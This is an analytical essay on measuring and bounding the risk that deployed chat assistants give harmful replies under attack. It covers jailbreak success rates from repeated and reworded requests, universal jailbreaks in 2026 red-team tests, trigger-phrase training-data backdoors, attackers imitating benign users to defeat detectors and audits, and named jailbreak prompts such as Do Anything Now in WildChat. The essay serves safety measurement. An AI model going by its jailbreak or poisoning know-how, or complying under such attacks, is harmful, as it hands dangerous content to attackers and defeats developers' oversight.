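If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.001, an attacker who makes k = 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who made ten attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing none succeed. Repetition matters for guarantees per conversation or per account, but not for guarantees per message.

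Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much an attacker gains by repeating a request without any jailbreak. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open-weight models. For each request, they first had the model generate one reply by always choosing the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. An automated judge scored every reply.

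| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie when each request gets one reply. One ranks as safer after a few samples per request, but the order reverses after more than about 1,000, so a short test can make the wrong model look safer.

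The judge's errors also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as harmful after 10,000 replies to each, even for a model that never misbehaved. It flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which is some reassurance, because its false alarm rate on that model's replies must have been below about 1 in 50,000.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, then sample replies from that version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, is an unbiased estimate of how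 often the original model would give a harmful reply.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies, the unsafe version gives one once in 10, and every harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version contains about 50 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies.

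If the researchers steer too hard, the unsafe version produces replies the original almost never would, and the estimates become erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a suitable strength, blend the two models' word probabilities, and can let the original model finish a reply the unsafe version began. On their benchmarks, the method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model but an outside auditor usually can't. The researchers tested only single requests to models that don't reason before answering.

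### Rewording and adapting

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which favors the developer, because few attackers would send the same failed message a thousand times. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewrites meant roughly the same thing, but the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

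An attacker would need about 900,000 tries with the original wording for a 57% chance of success, but only four with the most effective rewrite. The attacker doesn't know in advance which wording is most effective, but sending each of the 25 wordings four times takes only 100 messages. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 samples for 11% of requests with the original wording and 61% with the most effective rewrite.

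Repeated attempts require no skill or feedback, but an adaptive adversary, who learns from each reply, can do better. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success per try and learns enough from every 100 failures to double it. After 400 tries, the chance of at least one success is 78%, compared with 33% if the attacker had learned nothing.

With enough feedback, the chance that an attempt succeeds can jump almost to one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers safeguard tests in which government researchers posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden answers about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

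Breaking one of the best-defended systems took over seven hours of expert effort. For most of that time, a count of successful attacks would have made the system look robust. The Institute cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Under the definition used here, however, an answer that breaks the rule is a failure even if it is inaccurate or a novice couldn't use it.

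### Deployed models and fixed attack sets in 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the research organisation FAR.AI ran on four leading models in July 2026. The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. These combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. The testers ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

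| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Grok 4.5, 6% of randomly chosen attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those chosen by experts, although both sets used the same building blocks and the model was unchanged. When *a* is measured this way, its value depends on who chose the attacks. Even 77% isn't an upper bound, because the experts did not tailor their set to any one model.

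The zeros are good evidence that safeguards differ greatly between companies, but much weaker evidence about s. If the 1,000 attacks were a simple random sample, up to about 0.3% of the pool, or 300,000 attacks, could still be universal jailbreaks at 95% confidence. The test also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues say they deferred these methods to later versions because they are often more complex and expensive.

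Results for GPT-5.5 suggest how much this omission may matter. FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreaks for that model. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. Both results could be correct. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the Institute's test, and the Institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. So either the updates blocked the jailbreak before FAR.AI ran its tests, or FAR.AI's fixed set did not contain an attack that would have worked.

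A model that resists universal jailbreaks can still fail many times. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that worked for days without a human expert. Opus 4.8 resisted even the most effective family of attacks 89% of the time, but the campaign still produced 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five AI judges.

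Those counts should also be read with caution, since a campaign twice as long would probably have found more successes. The timing of the successes is more informative. When an attack worked, it did so within the first one or two steps. If every step had the same independent 11% chance, many successes would have come later. This looks more like the second model in the opening example, where some attacks work almost at once and others hardly ever do. In that model, an attacker does better to switch methods than to persist.

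### Forecasting the worst of many attacks

No test can cover every attack, but a developer may be able to predict from a small sample of queries how bad the worst query in a larger sample will be. Jones and colleagues do this using the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular query produces the harmful behaviour, or p(x) for a single type of failure. This probability can be informative even when every reply in the test was harmless, because a query that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 tries is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion.

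Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, a plot of the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them is close to a straight line at the top end. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

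Under this pattern, the exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, for the worst in 10,000 and about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60, for the worst in 100,000.

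Their main experiments used automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. At an ε of 1 in 1,000, the chat assistant would receive 10,000 to 90,000 adversarial conversations in one to nine days.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For a safety forecast, overestimating is better than underestimating. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large. With only ten data points, one unusual query in the test set can change the slope of the fitted line.

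Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation, but an attacker would accept any wording that helped. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query and counted any that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. This test was easier in one respect, because the developer already had queries that sometimes worked.

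Angell and colleagues make a related inference without extending a line. Let F(t) be the share of test queries whose failure probability is at most t. If new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

If 1% of test queries fail more than half the time, for instance, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does is again 63%. When 30% of the 7,725 rewrites were used to predict the rest, the predictions were close. The split seems to have been by rewrite, so for nearly every "unseen" query, the test set included the same request in other words. Predicting an unfamiliar request would be harder. The formula also gives no useful estimate for failure rates above the highest in the test, because F(t) is 1 above that point and the predicted chance is zero for any n.

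Both methods predict the worst of n draws from a fixed A. This quantity is neither a nor s, and the true s covers inputs that the sampling process might never produce. Taken literally, Jones and colleagues' straight line has no upper limit, so with enough queries it predicts a worst elicitation probability of nearly 1 for any model. That agrees with the cautious choice of s = 1, but it follows from the shape of the line, so it isn't evidence about the model.

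The fixed A is the more serious restriction. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and refitting the forecast as traffic arrives. Refitting would help with gradual change, but a newly invented jailbreak would not lie on a line fitted to earlier failures.

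### Shared jailbreaks

Once one person has found a method, others don't have to repeat the search. The UK AI Security Institute tested two systems released six months apart. One resisted for over seven hours, while an expert took ten minutes to break the other, which had a weakness that was already public. The systems also had different defences, so the public weakness doesn't explain the whole difference in time.

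Sharing also lowers the cost of an attack per user. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs at least $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The average cost for Grok 4.5 was about $58. But only the first attacker has to pay. If 10,000 people use a method that cost $14,000 to find, the cost averages $1.40 per person.

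Failures from a shared method happen close together in time. Suppose the assistant normally gets 10,000 adversarial conversations a day and 0.5% of them succeed. If the attempts were independent, there would be about 50 failures a day, and between 36 and 64 on about 19 days in 20. Now suppose a jailbreak that always works circulates on one day in 100. New people hear about it and try it, so adversarial conversations triple to 30,000, and all of them succeed.

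A developer who watched the service for 30 days would have a 74% chance of missing the bad day and would report 50 failures a day. The long-run average is about 350. Measuring for longer doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer averages ε and a separately. The daily values of ε average 1.02 in 1,000 and those of a average 1.5%, and their product gives only about 150 failures a day. The product is too low because the two rise together. In general,

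average of εa = (average of ε) × (average of a) + covariance of ε and a,

and the covariance is positive whenever a working jailbreak attracts attackers.

Setting s = 1 keeps a mixed guarantee valid when a rises, but not when ε rises. With the usual ε of 1 in 1,000, the bound allows about 10,010 failures a day, but the bad day has 30,000. A guarantee that holds every day would need to use the worst day's ε.

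Developers can shorten the periods when attacks succeed more often by patching known jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues avoided copying public jailbreaks word for word because they expected companies to have patched the widely circulated ones. In their view, the underlying mechanism survives, and an attacker can put it into new words. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can't patch open-weight models because they no longer host the weights. A jailbreak that works on a released copy keeps working for as long as people use that copy.

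### The number of attacks and their share

If K adversarial attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability a, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)^K. The number of benign conversations doesn't appear in this formula. The table uses a = 1/10,000.

| Total conversations a day | Adversarial conversations a day | ε | Expected successful attacks a day | Chance of at least one |
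|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

Doubling the benign traffic almost exactly halves ε, because nearly all the traffic is benign, but the chance of a successful attack stays at 63%. If a service instead grows tenfold while ε stays constant, the chance of a day without a successful attack drops from fair to almost zero.

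The adversarial share still determines the rate that a mixed guarantee limits. But the number of attacks matters more when even one success is too many, as with instructions for a weapon, because anyone who gets them can pass them on.

For a given average success rate, shared methods make a day with no successful attacks more likely, because attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If the 10,000 attempts were perfectly correlated, so that all succeeded or all failed, the chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successes would still be one a day, because all 10,000 attempts would succeed on the rare bad day. A developer who doesn't know how the attempts are related can still use Ka, the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, as an upper limit on the chance of any success. Here Ka is 1, so the limit is uninformative, but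 if a were 1 in a million, the limit would be 1%.

### Training on what users send

Some attackers plant material in the next model's training data instead of attacking the current model. Research on this threat has usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If the percentage were what determined success, adding clean data would dilute the planted material.

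Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to give the model a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger). A poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

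The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop that did not weaken the attack. For the largest model, a share of 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 such documents, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

The same held for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

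A backdoor like this leaves b unchanged and raises s to nearly 1, so replaying ordinary conversations would not reveal it. This is consistent with results in robust statistics showing that a small contaminated share typically does little damage, because those results concern averages over the clean distribution. A trigger that almost never occurs in that distribution can change the model's response completely without changing the average.

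The experiments did not include a full attack on a deployed assistant, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive realistic safety training. More complicated behaviours may also need more examples.

Attackers face a further obstacle when a service trains on its users' conversations, because a user writes only one side of each conversation. In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wrote both the harmful request and the obedient answer. Attackers of such a service would first have to get the current model to give the answer they want, or else influence training through ratings.

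Success also depends on the number of poisoned examples that reach the training set, which may be far smaller than the number sent. If the assistant's developer trains on 100,000 conversations drawn at random from a day's 10 million, attackers must send 25,000 to expect 250 in the sample. If benign traffic doubles and the developer still draws 100,000, they must send about 50,000. The extra benign traffic protects the model here only because the training set stays the same size. If the developer doubles the training set too, 25,000 is enough again.

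Earlier work on learning from chatbot users modelled them as a population with a given share of adversarial users. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta AI (2022) trained a small classifier on messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled correctly, and half were "trolls", who in the standard case gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of the labels were wrong.

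The classifier made errors on 4% of new messages with helpers only and 31% with the trolls included. Removing individual examples that looked mislabelled reduced the error rate to 19%. The best method also judged users by their whole record and dropped the worst ones entirely, which reduced it to 12%. Knowing exactly which labels were wrong would have reduced it to 8%. These results fit the theory of grouping data by user.

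No method worked against trolls who sent only hard-to-recognize unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 21%, none of the filters lowered it, and removing whole users raised it to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect these trolls were hard to counter partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of the same type.

The trolls needed a large share of the data because they were trying to make the classifier less accurate in general, and every honest label counteracted theirs. A backdoor attacker wants to produce a single response to a phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, so honest examples hardly counteract the poisoned ones. Filtering by user may not help much against backdoors either, because the attacker can spread 250 poisoned conversations over 250 accounts.

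## Estimating and bounding the adversarial fraction

If attackers may succeed every time, the adversarial term of a mixed guarantee is as large as the adversarial fraction ε, so the developer needs an upper limit on ε. A lower limit isn't enough, because a developer who knows that at least 1 message in 1,000 is adversarial still can't rule out that 1 in 10 is. But the easiest data to collect tend to give lower limits.

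### Comparing all traffic with known benign traffic

Suppose a developer knows the benign distribution B from a large sample of trusted users' messages, and the mixture P from a log of all traffic. Estimating what share of P comes from B is a mixture proportion estimation problem. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from physics, in which a detector records gamma rays from a source such as caesium-137 along with background radiation. Physicists know the source's energy spectrum from the laboratory and want to know what share of the recorded rays came from it.

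Suppose a chat assistant receives only three types of message: everyday requests, security questions and odd strings of characters. Suppose also that 2% of messages are adversarial, and that attackers never send everyday requests.

| | Everyday requests | Security questions | Odd strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign messages (B) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Adversarial messages (A) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| All traffic (P) | 88.2% | 9.82% | 1.98% |
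| P divided by B | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.98 |

If benign messages made up more than 98% of this traffic, they would include more everyday requests than the log contains. So at least 2% of the messages must be adversarial, and the true share is exactly 2%.

Now suppose the attackers imitate ordinary users half the time, so that A is 50% everyday requests, 25% security questions and 25% odd strings. Everyday requests rise to 89.2% of all traffic, and the smallest ratio of P to B rises to 0.991. The developer can conclude only that at least 0.9% of messages are adversarial, which is less than half the true share.

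The smallest ratio is the maximal proportion of B in P, a concept that Zhu and colleagues credit to Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. In general,

κ(P|B) = inf P(S)/B(S),

where the infimum (the greatest lower bound) runs over all sets S of inputs that have positive probability under B. It is the largest share of traffic that could be benign. The true benign share, 1 − ε, can't exceed it, so

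ε ≥ 1 − κ(P|B).

The same data give no upper limit, even if the developer has an unlimited amount. As Blanchard and colleagues show, we can relabel any share γ of the traffic from benign to adversarial without changing P:

P = (1 − ε − γ)B + (ε + γ)A′, where A′ = (εA + γB)/(ε + γ).

Taken to the extreme, every message in the log might come from attackers whose messages, taken together, happen to look like P.

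### Irreducibility and imitation

Blanchard and colleagues make ε identifiable by assuming that A is irreducible with respect to B, meaning that A is not a mixture of B and some other distribution, or equivalently that κ(A|B) = 0. Roughly, benign users must send some kind of message that attackers almost never send. The attackers in the table meet this condition because they send no everyday requests.

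The imitators break it. We can write their A as five-ninths B and four-ninths a distribution with no everyday requests. Since

κ(P|B) = (1 − ε) + εκ(A|B),

the lower limit on ε is ε(1 − κ(A|B)). Here that is 0.02 × 4/9, or about 0.009. If attackers imitated benign users perfectly, the limit would be zero.

Zhu and colleagues consider irreducibility reasonable in many classification problems, where each class has some members that can't be confused with the other class. But it can fail even without an adversary. For example, background radiation usually covers every energy that the source of interest emits, so no energy is unique to the source. Attackers can also make irreducibility fail deliberately by occasionally making ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe. A service could look for something attackers can't imitate, such as a company's long payment history, but an attacker using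 that company's stolen key has the same history.

The developer can't easily check the assumption either. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that checking it would require a sample from the unobserved component, which here is A.

For past traffic, the recipe requests that attackers send to blend in need not count toward the adversarial fraction, because they are harmless in themselves. The failure rate depends on which messages arrived, not on who sent them, and the mixed guarantee holds for any valid split of P into a benign part and a remainder. If the three types captured everything that affects failure, the developer could use 0.9% instead of 2% and still have a correct bound on last month's failure rate.

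But the developer can count last month's failures directly, so it needs ε for the future. The 0.9% doesn't cover people who asked for recipes last month but might all paste the same jailbreak later. The three types are also too coarse for this purpose, because an attacker's security question may be much more likely to cause a failure than a student's.

### What limited samples can show

Blanchard and colleagues prove that, even under irreducibility, no useful upper confidence limit on ε from a finite sample can hold for every possible B and A, because attackers' messages can be arbitrarily hard to tell from benign ones. They compare this to a significance test, which can reject the hypothesis that there are no attackers but can never confirm it. Their estimate of ε converges to the true value as the samples grow, but without further assumptions nobody can say how large the samples must be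 for a given accuracy.

Their impossibility result doesn't apply when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for messages of limited length. I doubt this exception helps a chat service, because the one message that attackers avoid could be any of the 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, and no sample could cover them all.

Lower limits also become weak when ε is small. Blanchard and colleagues give a general lower limit, found by searching a family of detectors for the one that best separates all traffic from the benign sample. Searching makes the limit less precise, by an amount that depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10 million messages in each sample, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points per sample, so the method would usually return a limit of zero unless more than about 2.4% of messages were adversarial.

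Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) propose a more practical estimate in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*. They train a classifier to distinguish the known component (here, benign messages) from the mixture (all traffic), then look at the cases it rates as most typical of the known component. If 10% of known benign messages and 9.9% of all traffic fall in this top group, the benign share is about 99%. The estimate is accurate if the top group contains no attacks, and any attacks in it lower the estimate of ε.

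In experiments with images and text, Garg and colleagues found that classifiers tended to isolate a reasonably pure top group, but nobody had designed those examples to fool the classifier. The method is also imprecise because it measures attackers by how much they dilute benign traffic. With 10 million messages in each sample and a top group of 10%, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, larger than an ε of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%).

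All of these methods also need a representative benign sample. Suppose spreadsheet questions make up 10% of messages from trusted business customers but only 5% of all traffic, because people at home rarely ask them. The ratio is 0.5, so the developer would wrongly conclude that at least half of all messages are adversarial.

Yao and colleagues reduce the error when irreducibility fails by moving a small, carefully chosen part of the mixture into the known component, which creates a new problem that satisfies the assumption. In their illustration, the known component makes up 50% of the mixture. Standard methods would estimate 70%, while theirs comes within about one percentage point of the true value. But their method still estimates a maximal proportion, so it doesn't turn the lower limit on ε into an upper one.

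Zhu and colleagues bring in outside knowledge about some of the cases. For any type of message x that benign users send,

1 − ε = (benign share of type x) × P(x)/B(x).

In the example with imitators, suppose the developer knew that at least 98% of everyday requests were benign. Then 1 − ε would be at least 0.98 × 0.991, so ε would be at most 2.9%. This is a real upper limit, but someone has to examine messages to establish the 98%.

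### Comparing all traffic with known attacks

A sample of attacks gives a limit in the direction the developer needs. By the same reasoning as before, but with A as the known component,

ε ≤ κ(P|A).

For the attackers in the table, half of attacks are odd strings, and all odd strings together make up 1.98% of traffic, so attacks can't exceed 3.96% of traffic. For the imitators, a quarter of attacks are odd strings, and all odd strings together make up 1.48% of traffic, so the limit is 5.9%. Both limits are above the true 2%, and calculating them doesn't require knowing B.

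The sample has to resemble the attacks that real users send. Suppose the developer's red team writes only odd strings, while the real attackers are the imitators. The developer would calculate an upper limit of 1.48%, which is below the true share, because the limit is valid only for attacks distributed like the red team's.

In practice, both samples may be impure. Messages from trusted accounts may include a few attacks, and messages from banned accounts will include many ordinary requests. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem for a detector that distinguishes neutrons from gamma rays. Physicists can't easily get a pure sample of either, and gamma rays may make up about half of the "neutron" sample.

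Two contaminated samples provably determine the pure distributions and both contamination shares if the shares add up to less than 1 and the pure distributions are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither is a mixture containing the other. Chat traffic may well violate mutual irreducibility. In the table, benign users send every type of message that attackers do, including a few odd strings. A method that assumed mutual irreducibility would attribute all the odd strings to attackers.

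### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Developers already use automatic detectors. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes Claude models that monitor conversations on Claude.ai, each prompted or fine-tuned to detect a specific kind of policy violation. The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material and accepts reports from users.

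The share of conversations that a detector flags is not ε, because detectors miss some attacks and flag some innocent conversations. A detector's sensitivity is the share of attacks it flags, and its specificity is the share of benign conversations it leaves alone. If f is the share of all conversations that it flags, then

f = ε × sensitivity + (1 − ε)(1 − specificity).

Solving for ε gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction and use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

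ε = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of the assistant's 10 million daily conversations, or 15,000. With a specificity of 99.9%, about 10,000 of these are false alarms and 5,000 are attacks. If the detector catches 80% of attacks, there are about 6,300 attacks a day and ε is about 0.06%. If it catches only 10%, there are about 50,000 and ε is about 0.5%.

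Small errors in specificity matter too:

| Specificity | ε if sensitivity is 80% | ε if sensitivity is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5% |

A developer who wants only an upper limit doesn't need to estimate specificity. Attacks that the detector catches can't outnumber the conversations it flags, so ε is at most f divided by the sensitivity, as in the last row. To get a lower limit without knowing the sensitivity, the developer can set it to 100% in the formula. This gives 0.05%, the limit Blanchard and colleagues derive for a single detector, before allowing for sampling error.

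The upper limit on the adversarial fraction ε depends on the detector's sensitivity, which attackers can lower. A developer can measure sensitivity only on known attacks, and the attacks it knows best are often those the detector caught. If half of all attackers switch to a method that the detector never flags, the true sensitivity falls by half. The developer would see fewer flags and, if it kept using the old sensitivity, would report a lower ε.

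A detector doesn't have to learn from known attacks, however. Blanchard and colleagues show that a developer can train one to distinguish benign messages from all traffic. This works because

P(x)/B(x) = (1 − ε) + εA(x)/B(x),

so the messages that are most over-represented in all traffic are also the ones most typical of attackers. If a thousand people paste the same innocent-looking sentence, no single copy looks suspicious, but the sentence becomes far more common than benign use would explain. Training of this kind may improve sensitivity, but it doesn't measure it.

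### Random audits

The most direct way to get an upper limit on the share ε of conversations that are adversarial is to read a random sample. The chance that n random conversations include no attacks is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n. A developer who reads n conversations and finds no attacks can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε was below about 3/n.

An audit of 3,000 conversations that finds no attacks can support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the fraction of conversations that are attacks. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 conversations, which would take 10,000 hours to audit at two minutes each. An audit that finds some attacks can still support a limit. If 10 out of 10,000 audited conversations are attacks, the upper limit is about 17 in 10,000.

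Random audits don't require knowledge of A or B, but they assume that auditors recognise every attack in the sample. If the auditors recognise only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. The developer can test them by planting known attacks in the sample, although this shows only how well they recognise attacks like the planted ones. A criminal whose questions look like a student's may get past every auditor. False alarms matter less because they only make the upper limit more cautious.

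Auditors also need access to all the traffic. If privacy rules keep them from reading 30% of conversations, to be safe they have to assume that all of those might be adversarial. The upper bound on the adversarial fraction is then above 30%, however few adversarial conversations they find in the rest.

Audits can complement a detector by helping to estimate its sensitivity. In the earlier example, a developer who doesn't know whether its detector catches 80% or 10% of attacks can audit 1,000 of the conversations that the detector did not flag. If it catches 10%, about 0.46% of the unflagged conversations are attacks, and the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one. If it catches 80%, the chance is only about 12%. A sample with no attacks would therefore be good evidence against the 10% figure, provided that the auditors can spot attacks that the detector missed. They may not be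 able to, because a disguise that fools the detector may well fool them too.

### Jailbreaks in WildChat

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) counts uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts in its public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which gives some idea of how often people attacked one early service. It treats an attempt as successful if an automatic filter judged the chatbot's reply toxic.

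| Jailbreak prompt | Times used | Users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% |

The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times in about 2.6 million exchanges, or roughly 0.4%, and about half of the attempts succeeded. At most 0.6% of users tried them, if we count each internet address as one user. Narotica was used most often, but more than twice as many people tried Do Anything Now.

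The 0.4% figure is a rough lower limit on ε for that service, because it leaves out every other jailbreak. It is weak evidence about other services or current use. WildChat didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to get round a chatbot's rules. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and today's attackers use different prompts.

Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity filters, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool, on every message. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and Moderation flagged 6.05%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both, and 10.46% by at least one. When the researchers checked messages that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic, so each filter missed many toxic messages.

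We can use the overlap between the filters to estimate how many toxic messages both missed. Moderation caught 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged. If it also caught 46% of all toxic messages, the 6.05% of messages it flagged implies that about 13% were toxic. This assumes that the filters make independent mistakes and raise no false alarms. If they tend to miss the same subtle messages, the true figure could be higher.

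Even a perfect count of toxic messages wouldn't give the adversarial fraction ε. The Moderation tool labeled 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual, and someone who asks for an explicit story and accepts a refusal isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. The count could also miss well-crafted jailbreaks, which may contain no toxic language.

The rates also varied widely between collections. Moderation flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M (another large set of real conversations) and 0.16% in ShareGPT. A developer that used one of these figures for its own service could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

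### Anthropic's ban counts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The count fell to 690,000 in the August 2025 update, then rose to 1.45 million in the January 2026 update and 11.4 million in the July 2026 update.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
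|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These counts don't bound ε in either direction. The most obvious reason is that Anthropic's updates don't give the total number of accounts. The 11.4 million would be 5.7% of 200 million accounts but about 1.1% of a billion.

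The count can be far too high because Anthropic bans people for many reasons. The first two updates mention only breaches of the Usage Policy. The later two add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules about supported regions, which *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) had revised. Someone in an unsupported country can lose their account even if they only ask for help with a spreadsheet.

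Breaches of regional bans and unauthorised resale may account for much of the total. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, cites a newspaper's account of Anthropic's stock-market filing. According to that account, between 5% and 7% of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 came from users who broke its access rules, for example by reselling access or using Claude where it isn't available. Anthropic said that finding and blocking such users takes time, and that they keep paying until they are blocked. The figure is second-hand, covers revenue rather than conversations, and includes people who may never have tried to defeat a safeguard.

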